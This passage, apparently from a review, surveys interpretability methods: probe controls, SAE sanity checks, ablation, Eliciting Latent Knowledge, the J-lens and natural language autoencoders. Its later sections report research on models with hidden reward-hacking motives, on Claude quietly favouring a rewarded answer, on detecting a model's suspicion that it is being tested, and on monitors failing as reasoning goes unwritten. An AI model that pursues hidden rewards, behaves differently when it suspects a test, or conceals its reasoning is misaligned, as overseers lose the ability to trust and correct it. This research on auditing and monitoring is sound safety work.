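All three probes were almost perfect on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons did nearly as well on random tags, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first). The first layer probably makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

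Later work questioned whether a high score on random tags always comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probing method that scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it was the least trustworthy method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the high score on random tags is that a layer that clearly records each word's identity already contains most of what the control task requires.

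Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer. Copying activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

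### Interpretable features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A separate language model described what each SAE feature responded to, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones the feature responded to. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

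A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. A rare word such as "serendipitous" therefore produces a recognisable pattern, and an SAE can devote a feature to it. The description "fires on the word serendipitous" would accurately describe the text, but not anything the network had learned. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a fresh random input every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

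In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find real concepts in trained models, and object only to using average scores as proof. A feature that responds to the same thing in several languages and in pictures, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, is much harder to explain as structure carried over from the input.

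Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Some of their SAEs had fixed random directions, some had fixed random encoders, and some had directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. These did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on the standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
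|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting chosen concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs still learned a great deal, so the result is a little less damning than it looks. A direction that had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point could still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, which may be enough to pick up a real feature. But the standard tests evidently cannot show that an SAE has found the right directions.

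Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

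This test was hard because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference typically shifts the reading for any one feature by about 0.45, nearly half the strength of a real signal. Even so, when all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type found 3 out of 3,200 and still reconstructed about two thirds of the variation.

### Descriptions that change with the dataset

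In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates in the last layer of BERT, a language model. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meanings of particular songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

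Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for coordinates, about the same as for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns were real, but they depended on the collection of text, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

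The top few inputs along almost any direction in the activation space tend to be alike, as they do in the image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues studied. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of that space, so the theme the top inputs share changes from one collection to the next. Similarly, the people who live furthest north in a city are neighbours and probably have things in common, but another city would give a different group, and you couldn't learn what "north" means from either.

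Testing on varied text reduces the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token, using text from many sources, and argued that such neurons should behave more consistently. It conceded that a neuron might still activate most strongly in only one kind of text. Tigges and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2026, because their descriptions had to predict a neuron's activations on new text. They also studied hidden units, whereas BERT's output coordinates are closer to those of a residual stream.

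### SAEs that disagree with one another

If an SAE finds a network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder weights and their decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

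The SAEs shared 42% of their features when they had about 33,000 each and were trained on a small language model, and 30% when they had 131,000 each and were trained on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on the small model and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had good descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another would have found.

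The overlap depends on the type of SAE. The older ReLU design was more consistent than TopK, but TopK was by far the best at finding the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Agreement between SAEs is therefore not a reliable sign that they have found the true features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement between SAEs matters less than the percentages suggest. The features that reappeared across SAEs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Many of these unstable features came from parts of the activation space that every SAE covered but each divided differently.

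For example, suppose two SAEs cover the same plane in a network. One might use three directions 120 degrees apart, and the other might use those directions rotated by 60 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point on the plane, but the closest directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no features would match under Paulo and Belrose's test. The choice of three directions would come from the SAE, even though the plane itself is in the network.

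The size of an SAE also affects what it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs for GPT-2 by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction contained new information, while one that made it worse repeated information the smaller SAE already had in another form. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

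They then trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE, to see whether those directions had parts. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with E. To test these breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the large SAE's directions, so the Einstein direction may contain something that its parts don't capture.

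Peng and colleagues later found that most features persist in larger SAEs, which is compatible with these results. The two studies differ on whether the features that larger SAEs add are basic units or combinations. Reconstruction alone cannot settle this, because the sparsity penalty can favour combinations.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, if 600 neurons are unrelated to a concept, about 30 should still pass a test for it at the usual 5% threshold.

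*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and should treat explanations as statistical estimates. On this view, researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure the error. They should then report the result's uncertainty and a comparison with networks that lack the mechanism. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

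The simplest version of the test runs the same analysis on many networks with random weights:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, *p* is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network, and 0.08 if seven do. The paper applies this to three uses of linear probes:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks.
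- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Places.** In a small language model, the vectors for the words of a place name already predicted its latitude and longitude fairly well, with an *r*² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 0.38. The trained layers raised it slightly, and the last ones clearly beat the random networks.

A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. Even a random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and "terrible" is a good clue to the reviewer's opinion. The test measures what the trained layers add to the input, so it can reject a concept that the network uses but that was already present in the input. However, the test takes little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold.

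Some researchers reject the statistical approach because they think each network implements one particular algorithm, which better methods will eventually find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they would still need evidence to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a related proposal based on the history of neuroscience. They want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and then ask separately whether the network uses the information it represents, what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across training runs. They offer no new experiments, but separating these questions shows that studies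 that seem to contradict each other may have tested different things.

### Who supplies the concept

Even a method that passes every control needs someone to say what the concept is. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) raises two philosophical problems with Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the closest concept from a fixed list.

The list may not include the right answer, in which case the best match will be wrong however high its score. Philosophers call this the "bad lot" argument. A list of objects, materials and colours is unlikely to include "a sharp V shape that opens outwards", which is what Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects.

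The same examples can also fit several concepts. Räz suggests that a network may represent a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. If every aeroplane in the collection is a shiny tube, measuring overlap with the outlines of aeroplanes can't distinguish the two concepts. Räz recommends combining several methods and making artificial images that separate such concepts, for example images of shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes.

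A language model can write the descriptions without a fixed list of concepts, but the difficulty remains because the model still has to choose among human words that fit the examples. Asking it to predict activations on new examples helps if the competing descriptions predict different activations on some of them.

### Ablating selective neurons

A neuron can match a concept well without mattering to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each neuron in several image classifiers was for its favourite class:

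selectivity = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *b* is its average activation for all the other classes. The score is 1 if the neuron responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. The researchers then ablated the neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

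Highly selective neurons mattered no more than others. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 images it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognised 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the neurons by how much ablating them reduced the network's accuracy at recognising it in the training images, then ablated groups of them and tested the network on new images. The four most important neurons for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

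| Neurons ablated | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. The other scenes showed the same pattern. On average, ablating the 20 most important neurons for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while ablating the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

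These results are compatible because losing accuracy on one class barely changes the overall score. If the test has equal numbers of images of each scene, a network that stopped recognising ski resorts would lose at most 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy (1/365). The loss was 0.7 points, so the 20 neurons must also have helped with some other scenes.

The two studies also measured different kinds of selectivity. Suppose a neuron in a CIFAR-10 network detects fur, and responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses but not to the other six classes. Its average response to any one of those four animals is three times its average response to the other nine classes, so its selectivity score is only 0.5, while a neuron that responds only to cats scores 1. Ablating the fur neuron could harm accuracy on four classes instead of one, so the less selective neuron could matter more overall,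 even though it detects something people can name. In line with this, Bau and colleagues found that neurons important to many scenes matched human concepts better than those important to one or none.

Redundancy may hide some of the damage in experiments that remove one neuron at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that when researchers removed several neurons together, selectivity did seem to help.

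Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks worked without selective neurons. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the data. So neurons that respond to one class may be partly a by-product of how networks learn. They may still be useful in a network that has them, and these results do not show whether networks need neurons that respond to simpler things such as snow or fur.

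### What a successful intervention leaves unproved

If ablating a neuron damages the expected behaviour, this shows that the neuron contributes to that behaviour, but not what it detects. Removing the snow neuron would make ski resorts harder to recognise even if it responded to any large white area rather than to snow, because ski resorts have both. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the neuron on white sand and on snow in deep shade.

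The size of the effect can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to the intervention. In an example from Hu, Jiang and colleagues, briefly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The brief silencing had disrupted other regions that could work without the silenced one. In language models, later parts of the network can partly make up for ablated attention heads, more on some inputs than on others.

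A network may also have two routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which neurons A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is active. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the output. A researcher looking for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the behaviour could therefore report either A or B, and a preference for simplicity would not decide between them.

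Forcing the neurons on reveals more than removing them. When the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 makes the output 1, so both must be connected to the output. It is obvious which intervention to try in this example, but nobody knows in advance which to try in a large network where some routes operate only in certain contexts.

Forcing activations can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues in which changing the activations in a chosen subspace had this result. A researcher who steers a network successfully therefore still has to show that the same activations occur, and have the same effect, without intervention.

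## How network representations can be translated into human concepts

Checking a network for a concept such as deception requires finding what in the network corresponds to it, and recognizing when nothing does. Nobody has a general method for this. A single human concept may correspond to dozens of features, as many of the HowNet sememes did. A network may also use concepts that no existing word fits, such as the chess plans that grandmasters had to learn from AlphaZero's examples.

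### Goals that lose their meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described an early version of the problem. Programmers may define an artificial agent's goal in terms of the agent's model of the world, or ontology. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it has no obvious way to tell which states meet the goal.

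The proposed solution was to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, then apply the old goal:

new value of state *s* = Σ *φ*(*r* given *s*) × old value of state *r*

Here *φ* is the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *r*. To find *φ*, de Blanc looked for two maps, one in each direction, that would let each model replace the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly.

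He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then corrected to five locations. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing in location 2 of the old model.

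| New location | Corresponding old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same, as most people would expect. The other goal becomes partly ambiguous, because the new middle location has no single counterpart. The search always returns some map, even for a term with no good counterpart, so someone would still have to decide how poor a match to accept. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

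Alignment researchers now call this task ontology identification. It means finding the parts of an AI system's model of the world that correspond to the things people care about. The task is harder for a neural network than for the agent in the corridor, because nobody has written out the network's model as a list of states.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how people could get a network to report the information it represents when they cannot check the answer themselves. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the predicted video would still look good, even though the network may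 have had to represent the theft to make that prediction.

They considered training a "reporter", an extra component that uses the network's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would supply the training answers for cases they could judge. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers equally well. A direct translator finds whatever in the activations represents the diamond and answers from that. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

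| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training on the first two cases cannot distinguish between the two reporters. Adding the third makes the problem worse if people label it from the video, because they would answer "yes" and training would penalise the direct translator.

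Whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator may depend on which is simpler. If the network has something close to a single variable for the diamond's location, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, direct translation could be simple. If it models the vault using concepts that people do not have, direct translation could be very complicated, while simulating a person would be about as hard as in the first case. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, but for each they described a situation where training might still produce the human simulator.

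### From a concept to a direction

Researchers who can supply examples of a concept can search for it directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose. To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
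2. For each zebra picture, calculate how the network's zebra score *f* would change if its activations *h* moved slightly along *v*: sensitivity = ∇*f*(*h*) · *v*.
3. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive.

The gradient, ∇*f*, lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the zebra score is 3*h*₁ − *h*₂², and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). For a picture with activations (1, 1), the gradient is (3, −2) and the sensitivity is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, so more stripes would raise the score. For a picture with activations (1, 2), the gradient is (3, −4) and the sensitivity is −1.4. If these were the only pictures, the share with positive sensitivity would be 50%.

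The last two steps test whether the output depends on the direction the probe found. A classifier can usually find a direction for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many random sets and rejected a concept unless its results differed consistently from 50%. This serves a similar purpose to the control tests for probes and gives researchers some way to conclude that a concept plays no role.

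They also checked the method by training networks on pictures with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong, and then removing the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The concept scores closely matched this reliance. People who instead looked at maps highlighting the pixels that mattered most identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

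The method depends on the quality of its examples. Someone looking for a direction that represents "the diamond is safe" would have to use videos that people had labelled, and the direction that best separated them might instead represent "the diamond looks safe".

### From neurons to descriptions

When researchers do not know which concepts to look for, they can have one language model describe each neuron or learned feature, and test how well a second model can predict activations from the description. Predicting every token is slow, and a network can have millions of learned features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an automated procedure with five new ways to score descriptions:

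- **Detection.** The model judges which passages contain an activation.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees passages with words marked, and judges whether the marks are in the right places.
- **Surprisal.** The score measures whether having the description makes the activating passages easier for a language model to predict.
- **Embedding.** A search program uses the description as a query, and the score measures how well it retrieves the activating passages.
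- **Intervention.** The experimenters steer with the feature, and the score measures whether the description fits the resulting text.

The same description can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "shall" in contracts, and its description is "legal text". The description would do well on detection, because the neuron fires somewhere in nearly every contract, but badly on fuzzing, because it doesn't specify which words activate the neuron. Intervening on the neuron might lead to a completely different description, since a neuron's effect on the output can be clearer than what activates it, as with the "John" neuron in Llama.

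A high score does not prove that a network learned the concept, since features of untrained networks can score well too. Even if every description were accurate, someone might have to combine thousands of them to interpret a single activation vector.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead converts an activation vector into a short list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced it in July 2026, builds on an older tool called the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for each token it could produce next. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The J-lens first corrects for changes between layers:

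1. Calculate how a small change to the activations *h* at layer *l* would change the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions and 1,000 pieces of text to get a single table, *J*.
3. To read a new activation vector, multiply it by *J*, rescale the result and apply the model's last step: token scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*). The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

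Averaging across texts separates a direction's general tendency to produce a word from its effect in one text. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 points in three texts. The average is 3, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". Another direction might change the score by 6, −3 and −3. The average is zero, so the lens would not associate that direction with "spider", despite the large effect in one text.

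In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Readings from the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

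The researchers also built representations of the middle steps without using the lens, then split each one into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-lens part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. A small part of the activations therefore seems to carry most of the information the model uses for this kind of reasoning.

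A word can appear in the lens's output without affecting what the model is doing. For a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representation changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same replacement.

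The lens can also miss concepts that the model is using. When Claude broke lines of text at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readings, although the model must have been tracking the length of the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does by representing it along a curve. Numbers appeared only when the model had to state the length or reason about it. So if "deception" is missing from a reading, the model may still be representing something that people would call deception.

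Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express. Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, distinguishes the space the lens defines from the model's "cognitive space", which the lens can only approximate.

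### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words does not show how the words relate to one another. "Reward" and "even" could mean that the model expects a reward for an even number, or that it is even more interested in a reward. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce several sentences about an activation vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the language model under study:

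1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of |*h* − *ĥ*|², where *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

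The final autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder would account for 70%, for example, if its average error were 0.15 and always guessing the average vector gave an average error of 0.50.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This kept the descriptions readable, but the verbalizer therefore began by imitating another model's guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

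An edited description can test whether the original one captured something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

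That edit could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common, even though the edit did not add any particular number.

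The autoencoders also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Their descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

In a harder test, AI auditors investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time. Without an autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

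Other tools let researchers ask a specific question about an activation vector. *LatentQA* describes how to train a language model to answer such questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the scores of their question-answering models by about 10%. A question can also suggest a plausible answer, so if a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

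### How a fluent translation can be wrong

The easiest errors to catch are false claims about the text. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about specific details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to reliably check any single claim.

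These checks work because anyone can compare a description with the text. They do not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning, which is what people most want to know.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which descriptions mean something different to the reconstructor than they ordinarily do. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the code, if there was one, did not depend on exact wording. But these tests would not detect a consistent mistranslation. If the verbalizer always wrote "suspicious" for activations that represent formality, the reconstructor could learn to convert "suspicious", or its French equivalent, back into formality. Editing a description and steering with the result is a better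 test, because if there were such a mistranslation, steering towards "suspicious" would make the model's output formal.

A description may also contain information that was not in the activation vector. The verbalizer in the auditing test began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights contained information about that motive. This helps an auditor, who only needs the clue to be correct, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the verbalizer translated the activations accurately.

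It is harder to notice what a translation leaves out than what it makes up. An autoencoder that accounts for 70% of the variation misses 30%, and the J-lens experiments suggest that a much smaller share can determine the model's answer. The choice of layer also affects what is left out. In the auditing test, the output of an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system's biases, but the output of those trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

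The most direct test of claims about a model's beliefs examined whether Claude suspected it was being tested. Researchers cannot observe suspicion directly, so they checked whether the descriptions changed when Claude's suspicion should change. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description suggesting suspicion. In seven of those ten evaluations, Claude never voiced suspicion. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Making the evaluations more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

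A verbalizer that only described the style of the text could produce much of this pattern, because evaluations are often recognizable by their style. Like the human simulator in the vault, it would report what a reader would conclude. Steering gives better evidence. The researchers kept the prompts the same and steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, and the rate rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations they first tried. This shows that the autoencoder can detect the direction used for steering, but not that it detects every form the suspicion might take. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Claude's own words did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to Claude's stated suspicions did not mention them.

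A closer match to the vault would be a model that represents a fact while everything in the text indicates the opposite. An audit found a case fairly close to this. A tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation gave the same result. But the researchers could do the sum themselves, whereas the people guarding the diamond have no independent way to check whether it is there.

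### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts have proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

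Translating these representations is urgent partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they do write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

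Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to translate.
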